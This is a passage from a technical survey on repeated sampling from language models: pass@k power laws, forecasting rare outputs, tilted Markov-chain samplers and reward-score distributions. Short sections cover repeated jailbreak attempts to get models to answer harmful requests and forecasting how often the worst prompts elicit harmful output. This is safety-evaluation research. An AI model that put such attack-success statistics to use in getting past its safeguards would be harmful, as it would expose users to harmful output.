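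The share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising across the whole range of sample counts. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Over the same range, Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite with one sample and 56% with 250. The Pythia models were an exception on CodeContests, where they solved no problems even with 10,000 samples. All these models are far behind current ones, but researchers still use the data.

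Brown and colleagues found that an *exponentiated power law* described most of the curves. It has the form log(c) ≈ a k^b, where c is the average pass@k over a benchmark's problems and the fitted constants a and b are both negative. The fit was noticeably poor on the formal proofs.

Some of the rare successes may be lucky guesses, since GSM8K and MATH count any output with the right final answer as correct. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K outputs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that were marked correct. Fifteen came from problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time. Of these, eleven had valid reasoning, one did not, and three belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. This suggests that most rare successes on GSM8K are not lucky guesses, but the check did not cover MATH or Pythia-160M, where guessing could matter more.

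A rare correct output is also of little use to someone who cannot recognise it. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems after 100 samples and 98.44% after 10,000. Over the same increase, the accuracy of the best method for choosing a final answer without seeing the solution rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. *ScaleDiag* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that locate points on a computer screen. The share of items with at least one correct prediction was 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points higher with eight samples than with a single most-likely prediction, but choosing the most central of the eight changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points.

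### Where the power law comes from

A power law for the average across problems is surprising because the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially. It is (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance that one sample is correct and k is the number of samples. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the power law by the spread of q across problems. They also confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems, but this would hold for any model because it follows from the independence of the samples alone.

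Three problems are enough to show the effect. Suppose their values of q are 1/10, 1/1,000 and 1/100,000.

| Samples per problem | Pass@k, q = 1/10 | Pass@k, q = 1/1,000 | Pass@k, q = 1/100,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 22% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1.0% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 70% |
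| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each problem goes from mostly failing to almost always succeeding as the number of samples grows about a hundredfold. The average success rate rises much more slowly, by roughly 14 to 18 percentage points for every tenfold increase between 10 and 100,000 samples, because harder problems start being solved as easier ones approach certain success. With only three problems, this slow rise ends once the hardest is almost always solved. A power law can continue only if there are always more problems with smaller q.

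Let q be the probability that one sample solves a given problem. After k samples, the unsolved problems are mostly those with q below about 1/k. Schaeffer and colleagues show that if the density of problems near q = 0 is proportional to q^(b−1), for some b above 0, the share of problems below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), and so is the average failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average failure rate implies a density of this form. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives that halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is 4 times as many for b = 1/2 and 16 times as many for b = 1/4.

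That paper also proves that the average pass@k is always lower than one would predict from the average success rate. The average success rate in the table is 3.4%. If all three problems were equally hard, this would give a pass@100 of 97%, but the actual average is 37%.

A power law in repeated sampling is not evidence that high-reward outputs lie in rare tails. The heavy tail in this explanation is a tail *across prompts*, made up of problems the model rarely solves. A rare tail, as defined earlier, concerns how the model reaches a good output on *one* prompt. The numbers in the table would be the same whether the high-reward outputs for all three problems were separate modes or rare tails.

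The explanation predicts that the failure rate will not follow a power law if there is no group of problems with very small q. Besides Pythia's results on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues used data on jailbreaking, where an attacker tries repeatedly to make a model answer a harmful request. Most of the models followed a power law over 159 requests, but the failure rate for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell faster. Every request to that model succeeded within the sampling budget, so the group with very small q was missing.

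### How far success counts can be extrapolated

If the spread of q determines the curve, it can be estimated from a modest number of samples and used to predict pass@k at larger k. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with a known exponent. Their method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the curve, which they equate to using two to four orders of magnitude less compute. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) instead improves the data by sampling hard problems more often. It derives an ideal number of samples for each problem, proportional to √(q(1 − q)^(2k−1)), which is largest at q = 1/(2k). For pass@10,000, problems with q near 1 in 20,000 would therefore get the most samples.

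These forecasts have started to influence how people plan training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds the power law in k to a formula for choosing model size and training data. It assumes that q follows a beta distribution, a two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show how much such assumptions contribute. If an evaluation takes one sample per problem and half the samples succeed, every problem could have a success probability q of 1/2, or half the problems could have q = 1 and the rest q = 0. One sample per problem cannot distinguish these cases, however many problems the benchmark contains, but pass@10 is 99.9% in the first and 50% in the second. In general, n samples per problem determine only the averages of q, q², …, qⁿ across problems. Pass@k depends on powers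 up to q^k, so when k is greater than n, the counts are usually consistent with a range of pass@k values. Adding problems makes the estimates of these averages more precise, but estimating the averages of higher powers requires more samples per problem.

Singh and Singh measured this range on Brown and colleagues' data by calculating which failure rates would be compatible with the results of an evaluation with fewer samples per problem but unlimited problems. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the failure rate after 1,000 samples was 3.1%. With 16 samples per problem, the results would have been compatible with any rate from 0.003% to 7.6%, a factor of more than 2,600. With 64 samples, the range would have narrowed to 3.08–3.19%.

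On GSM8K, the same model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 samples, while its success rate on every other problem in the released data was above 20%. After 1,000 samples, that problem accounted for all the remaining failure. A fitted beta distribution smoothed over it and predicted a failure rate at least 85 times too low.

Problems with no successes are even harder to interpret. On CodeContests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of 140 problems. For each of these, the 95% upper confidence bound on q is about 3 in 10,000, so q could be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴⁰. *When More Sampling Hurts* treats problems with q = 0 as setting a ceiling that no amount of sampling can raise. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every string a positive probability would eventually solve every problem, though the disagreement has no practical consequence when q is 10⁻⁴⁰.

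Problems that a model never solves with ordinary sampling can respond very differently to a new sampler. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in text in blocks, and adds a penalty that pushes the samples for a prompt apart. On GSM8K, the modified sampler found a correct answer for 33 of the 61 problems that the ordinary sampler never solved. On MATH, it did so for only 17% of such problems. Some of these gains may be luck, since a second batch from the ordinary sampler would also solve a few.

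### Forecasts from the most vulnerable prompts

The power law for average pass@k depends on the prompts with the smallest q. For unwanted behaviour, the largest q matters more, because a few unusual prompts may cause most of the failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the largest q among many prompts after testing only a few.

If a model receives m different prompts once each and shows the behaviour with probabilities q₁, …, q_m, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − q₁) × … × (1 − q_m). This is pass@k with a different q for each attempt. To estimate the large values of q that a small test misses, Jones and colleagues convert each q into a score, −log(−log q). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that at high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls along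 a straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

This means that −log q for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has q = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has q = 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ q has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives about 1.8, so the forecast q for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 1.7%.

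Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the largest q among 10,000 to 90,000. For harmful requests, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a method that fits a log-normal curve to all the data. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It gave false reassurance by being too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

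Each forecast depends on ten values and can change considerably with the choice of test prompts. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which would be false if an attacker adapts. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Most of them measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities, so they missed other wordings of the same content. A smaller experiment that sampled full outputs also had good results. Both versions use a single number, q, for each prompt, which gives no information about how the model reaches the behaviour.

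### The cost of a search with only a final score

Success counts can't separate modes from tails, but they do determine what the search costs when a sampler sees nothing except scores on finished outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study samplers that draw whole outputs and see the probability and score of each one. They measure difficulty by *coverage*, which compares the base model p with some better distribution π that one would like to match. The coverage coefficient is the average of π(x)/p(x) over outputs x drawn from π, and a stricter version takes the maximum of this ratio. (Brown and colleagues use the word differently, for the share of problems solved.)

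Suppose π is the base model restricted to A. Restriction multiplies the probability of every good output by 1/q, so both versions of the coefficient equal 1/q. For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues bound the expected shortfall in reward by two terms. With rewards between 0 and 1, and up to constant factors, these are

exp(−qN) + √(N ε²)

The left term is approximately the chance that all N samples miss A. The right term accounts for errors in the score, where ε² is the score's mean squared error on ordinary outputs. This term grows with N because a larger batch is more likely to include a bad output with a mistakenly high score. With q = 10⁻⁶ and N = 3 million, the bound is useful only if ε is below roughly 0.0006.

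Huang and colleagues saw this effect when they drew 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini for each GSM8K problem. Choosing among them with the weakest of four reward models gave 5.6% lower accuracy than taking a single sample, while choosing with the largest reward model gave 13% higher accuracy. They propose an algorithm that limits the loss of accuracy by accepting answers with a probability that depends on their score, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring one. The algorithm still needs good answers to appear among the samples.

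Even with a perfect score, any method needs at least on the order of 1/q scores to find A in the worst case. In one such case, the possible outputs form 1/q groups, each with probability q, and A is one of these groups, chosen at random. Outputs in A score 1 and all others score 0. Each 0 rules out only one group, so N scores find A with probability at most qN. For q = 10⁻⁶, an even chance of success takes at least 500,000 scores. Best-of-N needs about 693,000, so it is close to optimal. Knowing p exactly would not lower the 500,000 minimum, and neither would using earlier results to choose what to score next, because every failure gets the same score.

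Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a related bound for algorithms that learn to match the tilted distribution. In the notation used here, with rewards between 0 and 1, these algorithms need at least on the order of min(C, e^λ) calls to the model, where C is the strict coverage coefficient of the tilted distribution. A weak tilt takes few calls because it hardly changes the model. At λ = 2, no output becomes more than about 7.4 times as likely. At λ = 13.8 with q = 10⁻⁶, where A receives half the probability, C is about 500,000. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) had proved a lower bound that also grows with coverage, whether or not the algorithm adapts its queries.

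Foster and colleagues count the rewards an algorithm observes separately from its calls to the model. An algorithm may need few rewards if the reward depends in a simple way on known features of the output. But it must still find outputs worth scoring, and the bound on calls applies to that search.

Knowing the scoring rule is also not always enough to produce a correct answer. Botta and colleagues construct a task from the knapsack problem, in which the model must choose numbers from a list of whole numbers so that they add up to a given total. The model writes a string of bits that marks the chosen numbers. Checking a string only requires adding up the chosen numbers, but producing a correct one is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

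A sampler can beat the 1/q bound if it has information that is unavailable in the worst case. The gradually rising score provides such information on the graded prompt, and a verifier for partial outputs can provide it on the end-scored prompt. Huang and colleagues suggest looking inside the model, for example at its learned representations, but leave this to future work.

Foster and colleagues analyze an algorithm that explores step by step, assuming that the value of a partial output is a linear function of known features. They prove that, under this assumption, the computation required depends on the model's coverage of single tokens rather than whole outputs, through the same single-token factor as in Rohatgi and colleagues' analysis. Good features would therefore greatly reduce the computation needed on the graded and end-scored prompts. The guarantee offers no comparable reduction on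 the branch prompt, where all the difficulty lies in one choice.

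## Hard-to-read stories from a small language model

A readability formula gives every text a number, so a sampler can move from ordinary outputs to very rare ones in small steps. This is harder with proofs or programs, which often get only a pass or a fail. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study how often TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, writes 100-token completions that are very hard to read. High reward here means only that a text scores as difficult, so the high-reward set A can contain nonsense as well as sophisticated prose.

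### The readability index

The score is the automated readability index (ARI), which uses only the lengths of words and sentences:

ARI = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

In a July 2026 talk on the paper, Dorman and colleagues gave the example "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?" It has 32 letters, ten words and two sentences, so it scores −3.86. "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling." scores 2.26 because its words are longer on average and its one sentence is longer.

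The formula doesn't measure meaning and has no upper limit, so a text consisting of a single 200-letter word would score 921.

### From tilted chains to one probability

The sampler is a Metropolis–Hastings chain that resamples the suffix after a cut chosen uniformly at random. It uses the same acceptance rule as for the artificial prompts, with ARI as the reward. Physicists developed this method, called *transition path sampling*, for the paths of physical systems. If completions can differ in length, the rule must also include a factor of the old length divided by the new length, because a given cut is less likely to be chosen in a longer text.

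In the talk's example, the chain accepts the move from a score of −3.86 to 2.26 with probability 1. It then proposes "The sky is blue, radiant and cloudy.", which scores 0.91. The chance of accepting this drop is 0.87, which corresponds to a tilt of λ ≈ 0.1. At λ = 1, the chance would be 0.26.

Dorman and colleagues raise the tilt in stages, a procedure called annealing, because a chain that started at a strong tilt would begin far from the texts it is meant to sample. Each chain runs for a fixed number of steps at a weak tilt, and its last completion becomes the starting point for the next tilt. One set of chains moves towards hard texts and another towards easy ones.

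Two filters then remove unreliable samples. The first discards the opening 10% of each run, when the chain may still depend on its starting point. The second compares parallel chains at the same tilt using the *Gelman–Rubin statistic*. For long runs, the version used here is approximately

1 + (variance of the chains' average scores) / (average variance of scores within a chain)

If the chains all sample the same distribution, their averages are close together and the statistic is near 1. Dorman and colleagues discard a tilt if the statistic reaches 1.1. For example, if scores within each chain have a standard deviation of 2, they discard the tilt once the standard deviation of the chains' averages reaches about 0.63.

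The remaining samples come from tilted distributions, so hard texts are heavily overrepresented. This distortion has a known size, so it can be undone. Suppose the only possible scores were 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities of about 1, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶. A tilt of λ = 1.38 multiplies a text's weight by about a thousand for every five points, so a tilted chain would visit each score about a third of the time. Dividing the counts by 1, 10³ and 10⁶ would recover the original probabilities from a few hundred samples.

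With several tilts, each sample x gets the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σⱼ [aⱼ exp(λⱼ r(x)) / Z(λⱼ)]

where aⱼ is the share of all samples taken at tilt λⱼ, and Z(λⱼ) is the constant that makes that tilted distribution sum to one. To estimate q, one adds up the weights of the samples in A and divides by the total number of samples. The constants are unknown, but each is itself an average that the pooled samples can estimate, which gives one equation per tilt. The method solves these equations together. It is called the *multistate Bennett acceptance ratio*, or MBAR, and comes from computational chemistry.

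The base model's probabilities cancel out of the weights, as they do in the acceptance rule, so the procedure needs only completions and their scores. It can therefore work on a model whose parameters are secret, as long as the model can continue a partial text.

Neighbouring tilts must produce overlapping ranges of scores, because otherwise the relative size of their constants can't be determined. Dorman and colleagues measure this overlap by estimating the probability of seeing a sample from one tilted distribution in another, and require at least 0.03 for neighbours. This is harder to achieve with a pass-or-fail score, which has no intermediate values. They recommend replacing such a score with a smoother one that correlates with it, such as a count of suspicious words. Liu and colleagues instead estimate safety-related probabilities by allocating more of their samples to promising prefixes.

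### The comparison with direct sampling

For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million ordinary completions, totaling about 420 million tokens. The chains produced about 8 million completions for a similar number of tokens, because a random cut leaves, on average, only half of each completion to rewrite. The final estimate used about 7 million of these, including 200,000 ordinary samples.

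The hardest texts from direct sampling scored about as high as the hardest in the training data, while the recombined samples extended well beyond that. The recombined estimate also had much narrower confidence intervals in the tails, relative to the estimated values. In a smaller test on four other story openings, the tilted chains reached further than direct sampling in every case except the easy end of the scale for one opening. Dorman and colleagues suggest that a different series of tilts might help there.

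The talk's claim of a 10⁸-fold improvement is based on the method estimating probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples. A million direct samples would contain, on average, one event with a probability of 10⁻⁶, which is 10⁸ times 10⁻¹⁴. But according to the paper, the method used about eight times as many completions. The fair comparison is with the 4.2 million direct samples that the same token budget would allow, which on average contain one event with a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. That makes the improvement about 2 × 10⁷-fold. It could be up to twice that for someone interested only in hard texts, since the chains used part of the budget on easy ones.

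Even the corrected factor applies only at the far end of the tail. For common scores, independent samples are at least as useful as correlated ones from a chain. The talk also does not say whether 10⁻¹⁴ refers to readability or to the study's other score, the log-probability of the completion. (Tilting by log-probability with strength λ gives the power distribution with α = 1 + λ.)

Direct sampling cannot check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁴. If an event never appears in 4.2 million samples, the paper's 96% confidence interval for its probability runs from zero to about one in a million. Dorman and colleagues therefore had to judge the accuracy of the smallest estimates from the chains themselves, which they did by recomputing the histogram from only the first half of the run at each tilt. The estimate changed little for most scores, but for some in the tails the change was nearly as large as the estimate.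 They conclude that these tail values may still change substantially but are probably of the right order of magnitude.

That conclusion depends on the direction of the change. If the full-length estimate is 10⁻¹² and the change is about as large, the half-length estimate was either about 2 × 10⁻¹² or close to zero. A fall by a factor of two would be harmless, but a rise from nearly zero would mean that the chains had only just reached most of the relevant texts and that longer runs might reach more.

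The changes ranged from slightly less than half the width of the confidence interval to about equal to it. Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend running longer chains rather than more of them. More chains would reduce random error, but each one would still stop too early.

### Repetitive text at the top of the scale

To see what the rare texts looked like, Dorman and colleagues generated another 2.1 million completions with shorter runs. They compared each text's readability index with its probability under the model and counted how often a token immediately repeated.

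For most completions, probability fell slightly as the score rose, as one would expect of a single tail in which harder stories are gradually rarer. But some completions with extreme scores were far harder to read, by the index, than almost anything in the training data, and the model still gave them a high probability. These were often highly repetitive. In one, a friend's name soon changes from "Trurururu" to "Trurururururu". The syllable "ru" is then also added to the word for the other rhinos, and the text ends by repeating it about 50 more times.

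Such a text scores well because a long run of syllables without a space counts as one huge word. It can also be a very probable string, since once the repetition is established, the model gives a high probability to each further repeat. Suppose each token of an ordinary 100-token story has a probability of 0.3. The whole story then has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. Suppose another completion starts with 30 such tokens, enters a repetition through five tokens with a probability of 1/100 each, and continues with 65 repeats at 0.98 each. Its probability is about 5 × 10⁻²⁷, or 10²⁶ times that of the ordinary story. The model would still take those five steps only once in 10¹⁰ attempts, so the repetitive text is a high peak with little probability mass.

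The histogram of scores does not show this change in the kind of text. A story with long words can have the same score as a string of nonsense syllables, and the estimate adds their probabilities together. If A has a high threshold, its q may mostly measure how often the model falls into repetition, so a user who wanted sophisticated stories would learn little from it.

Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on simple patterns such as repetition when it writes outside the range of its training data. They add that a simple filter could limit consecutive repeats. Such a filter would miss loops that alternate between two tokens, because they never have the same token twice in a row.

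### Earlier examples of probable nonsense

Researchers had already found poor text among language models' most probable outputs, mostly by searching for the single most probable string. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne reported the empty translations described earlier, and other searches for high-probability text had also found degenerate outputs. One explanation was that the models might assign these strings far more probability than they have in real text. Another was that the most probable string is a bad thing to look for.

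*MAP's not dead yet* proposes a different cause. Even a perfect model can have a nonsensical peak if its training data contain a small amount of *low-entropy noise*, meaning errors that produce the same few strings again and again. Suppose one training document in a billion is empty by mistake, and that the most probable genuine story has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A model that matches the data exactly gives the empty output a probability of 10⁻⁹, which is 10¹¹ times that of any story. In general, if a share ε of the data is noise, a noise string becomes the peak when

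ε × P(string | noise) > (1 − ε) × P(most probable genuine text)

The right-hand side usually shrinks rapidly as texts get longer, because there are more ways to write them. In the example, any contamination rate above one document in 10²⁰ would be enough to create a peak, but only if the same noise repeats across documents. If the same one-in-a-billion share of errors were spread evenly over 10³⁰ different strings, each would have a probability of only 10⁻³⁹ and none would be a peak.

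If this account is right, ruling out the noise should reveal better peaks. *MAP's not dead yet* tests this by searching exactly for the most probable output of a given length, which excludes the empty output. These outputs were more fluent and more relevant than the unrestricted peaks, for both translation systems and language models. Various kinds of degenerate peaks remained in LLaMA-7B, which has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as TinyStories-8M, so the problem is not limited to very small models.

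The contamination argument does not fit the rhino story well, because it concerns strings that recur in the data, and Dorman and colleagues describe the repetitive completions as unlike anything in the training stories. A few corrupted stories could have taught the model to repeat syllables, but the ordinary repeated phrases of children's books could also have taught it to continue any repetition. In either case, the probability of the exact string comes from the model's generalisation.

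### Why the chains got stuck

Chains with a strong tilt towards hard text often got stuck in repetitive completions. Some stayed at a single completion with an extreme score because almost every proposed change would have lowered the score. This would be expected if the completions formed a separate mode, but a poor move set can also cause it.

Suppose a repetitive completion scores 15 and a fresh ordinary one would score 2. To remove the strange name at the start, the sampler has to cut the story before the name, and only one cut in ten falls in the first ten tokens of 100. The model then rewrites nearly the whole story and usually produces an ordinary one. At λ = 1, the chain accepts a drop of 13 points with probability e⁻¹³, or about one in 440,000. At λ = 0.1, it accepts the same drop more than one time in four.

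Dorman and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They propose using a model that can fill in the middle of a text, which could replace the name and keep the rest of the story. They also suggest parallel tempering, which would let a stuck completion move to a chain with a weaker tilt.

A chain also got stuck on the graded prompt, in this case for about a million proposals, because its first choice was wrong. Successes on that prompt were a rare tail by construction, so a stuck chain is not by itself evidence of a separate mode.

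The chains started from ordinary stories and often reached the repetitive texts, so from the texts they already held, the next step towards repetition cannot have been much rarer than one in a million. If reaching the repetitive texts had required a single choice with a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, as on the branch prompt, tilting would not have helped to find them, and the study's about 8 million proposals would have found them roughly once in twelve million repetitions of the whole study. The rhino story suggests how the chains could have got there. A slightly longer name raises the score a little, the chain keeps it, and the model is then more likely to make the next name longer still.

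On this evidence, the repetitive texts are more likely a rare tail or a mixed case than a purely separate mode. If their total probability is on the order of 10⁻¹⁴, a one-in-a-million step would account for six of the fourteen powers of ten, and other steps would have to account for the rest. One of the steps could still be a fairly sharp jump. Cutting a repetitive completion after each token and running the model many times from each cut would show how V rises, which would settle the question for that completion.

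The discarded samples provide only limited evidence about whether the high-reward stories form separate modes. Dropping the first 10% of each run removes about 0.8 million completions, which is most of the difference between the 8 million generated and the 7 million used. Although rounded, these figures suggest that the Gelman–Rubin filter removed relatively few samples. A tilt fails that filter when its chains have different average scores, for example because some are stuck in repetition and others are not. Failure shows that the chains have not mixed, but either an isolated region or a bad move set would cause this. Comparing half-length with full-length runs is also inconclusive, because the estimate can change through slow movement within one region or late discovery of another.

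The filter can also miss a failure because it compares only the chains' scores, not their texts. Two chains stuck in different nonsense with the same score would appear to agree. Chains that had all missed the same region would also appear to agree. This second failure matters most for separate modes, because if a region can be reached only through a sufficiently improbable choice, it would not show up in the chains, the confidence intervals or the longer runs.

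Tilting multiplies the probability of all texts with the same score by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. This property allows a stricter check of convergence. Among completions that score 12, for example, the share of repetitive ones should be the same at every tilt. If it were 5% in weakly tilted chains and 90% in strongly tilted ones, at least one set of chains would not have converged, even if every average score agreed. MBAR relies on the same property when it pools samples by score alone. The check cannot detect a region that none of the chains has visited.

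## Reward scores under a reward model

Samplers for practical tasks more often use a *reward model* than a fixed formula like the readability index. A reward model is a neural network trained on pairs of answers to give the better one a higher score. Its scores vary continuously even when a problem has a single right answer, so the scores for one prompt can be plotted as a histogram. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith report that these histograms have two peaks. The two peaks change how the average reward responds to the tilt λ, but they are weak evidence about whether the high-scoring answers form a separate region of text.

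### Two normal curves for one prompt

Faria and Smith drew 1,024 answers to each of nine randomly chosen GSM8K problems from Tülu3-8B-SFT, an open model. They scored the answers with a reward model from the same family and fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to each problem's scores. Each component has its own mean, variance and share of the answers. They report the same pattern with all three reward models they used.

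The only evidence for the fit is visual. Faria and Smith do not test whether two components fit better than one or three, and a mixture of two normals has five adjustable parameters, enough to fit many skewed distributions. *BEACON* (2025) finds roughly normal scores for some prompts and skewed scores for others. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares 8,192 scores per prompt with a normal distribution and also finds clear departures from it.

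Faria and Smith suspect that the peaks come from the reward model's training, which pushes the scores of preferred and rejected answers apart. If they are right, the peaks reflect the reward model more than the text. They attribute the normal shape of each peak to the central limit theorem, because a network's output is a sum of billions of terms. This argument is weaker, since the theorem does not hold if the terms depend strongly on one another.

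The histograms only describe fairly common answers. A component with a weight of 10⁻⁴ would be absent from 90% of batches of 1,024 answers.

### How tilting changes the scores

Suppose the scores under the base model are normal with mean m and variance s². Tilting multiplies the density at each score r by e^(λr), which adds λr to the exponent of the normal curve. Completing the square gives

λr − (r − m)²/(2s²) = −(r − m − λs²)²/(2s²) + λm + λ²s²/2

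The squared term on the right describes a normal curve with the same variance as before and a mean of m + λs². Tilting therefore moves the mean by λ times the variance. The remaining terms do not depend on r, so they cancel when there is only one component. In a mixture they change the weights. A component with base weight wᵢ, mean mᵢ and variance sᵢ² gets a new weight proportional to

wᵢ exp(λmᵢ + λ²sᵢ²/2)

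For example, suppose the main component has mean 0, the high component has mean 5 and weight 10⁻⁴, and both have variance 1. If A is the set of answers that score at least 5, then q is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and less than 1% of it comes from the main component's tail. Because the variances are equal, tilting multiplies the ratio of the high component's weight to the main component's weight by e^(5λ). The two weights are equal when e^(5λ) = 9,999, or λ ≈ 1.84.

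| λ | Average reward, main component alone | Share of the high component | Average reward, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5% | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 15% | 2.27 |
| 1.84 | 1.84 | 50% | 4.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 69% | 5.44 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 96% | 7.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 99.7% | 7.98 |

A single normal's average reward rises at a constant rate as λ increases. The mixture's average follows it closely at first, then rises steeply. Between λ = 1.40 and λ = 2.28, the high component's share goes from 10% to 90% and the average reward rises by 4.9, compared with 0.88 for the single normal. At any λ, the slope of the average reward with respect to λ equals the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution, which is 1 for the single normal and 7.25 for the mixture at the crossover. Measuring the average across a range of λ values could therefore reveal a component too rare to appear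 in a histogram, provided the sampler reaches it.

When the variances are equal, the crossover is at about λ = log(1/w)/d, where w is the high component's weight and d is the distance between the means. For w = 10⁻⁶, this gives 2.76 when d = 5 and 13.8 when d = 1. The second value is the same as for a reward of 0 or 1 with q = 10⁻⁶.

The jump would be hard to predict from ordinary samples. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fits a normal curve to the top 20% of scores and uses it to predict the results of further sampling. It reports a close fit in nine cases from competition mathematics, even though the rest of each histogram was skewed or had several peaks. In the worked example, the top 20% of a thousand scores would usually fit a normal curve just as well. Extending that curve would predict a best score of about 4.4 among 100,000 samples,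 but the actual best would be about 6.5 because about ten of those samples would come from the high component.

If the variances differ, the component with the larger variance eventually dominates as λ increases, whatever the means, because its weight grows with λ²s²/2. A strong tilt can therefore be harmful. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that correct answers had higher average scores but incorrect ones often had larger variance. Suppose half the answers are correct, with mean 2 and variance 1, and half are incorrect, with mean 0 and variance 4. Tilting raises the share of correct answers to 66% at λ = 2/3, but the share returns to 50% at λ = 4/3 and falls to 12% at λ = 2, where the rest are wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly.

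The normal approximation also becomes inaccurate at strong tilts if the score has a maximum. On the graded prompt, the number of right choices has mean 10, variance 5 and a maximum of 20, and its histogram looks close to normal. At λ = 1, the shift formula gives an average of 15 right choices, near the true 14.6. At λ = 3.3, it gives 26.5, which exceeds the maximum, while the true average is 19.3.

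### Peaks in the scores and regions of text

Every output scores either 0 or 20 on the branch prompt, and either 0 or 1 on the end-scored prompt. On both prompts, a share of 2⁻²⁰ of the outputs gets the higher score, so the histograms are identical once the scores are put on the same scale. The average reward then responds to tilting in the same way on both prompts, even though the high-scoring outputs form a separate mode on the branch prompt and a rare tail on the end-scored prompt.

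A histogram of reward scores can have two peaks even when the answers are almost identical. Suppose a model always solves a problem correctly up to the last line, where it makes an addition error half the time, and the reward model gives five extra points for the right result. The histogram then has two equal peaks, but the answers in them differ in only one number. A sampler that cuts a lower-scoring answer just before that number and regenerates the rest moves to the higher peak half the time.

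A single peak in the scores doesn't rule out separate regions either. A proof by induction and a proof by contradiction may get the same score even if the model almost never chooses contradiction. Tilting then multiplies the probabilities of both proofs by the same factor, so no sweep of tilts can separate them. Finding the separation requires examining the text, particularly where V rises along it.

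### The comparison with best-of-N

Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, samples from the tilted distribution using the same kind of suffix-resampling chain as Dorman and colleagues. It returns the most common final answer among the chain's samples or, for open-ended tasks, the output that overlaps most with the others.

The table gives their accuracy in percent with 1,024 samples per problem from Tülu3-8B-SFT. MATH500 has competition mathematics problems, TruthfulQA has misleading questions, MMLU-Redux has questions on academic subjects, and IFEval has detailed instructions. Weighted voting draws ordinary samples and weights each vote by e^(λr), so it estimates the same tilted distribution as the chain.

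| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Weighted voting | QAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 |

QAlign beats best-of-N by 13.6 points on average, but most of this gap probably comes from voting. Plain majority voting, which uses no reward model, beats best-of-N by 8.8 points. Comparing QAlign with weighted voting is more informative about the effect of QAlign's chain, because the two methods share a target distribution. QAlign leads weighted voting by 7.9 points, or by 3.3 excluding IFEval, where weighted voting did unusually badly. QAlign also generates only about half as many tokens for the same number of samples, but it has to generate the samples sequentially.

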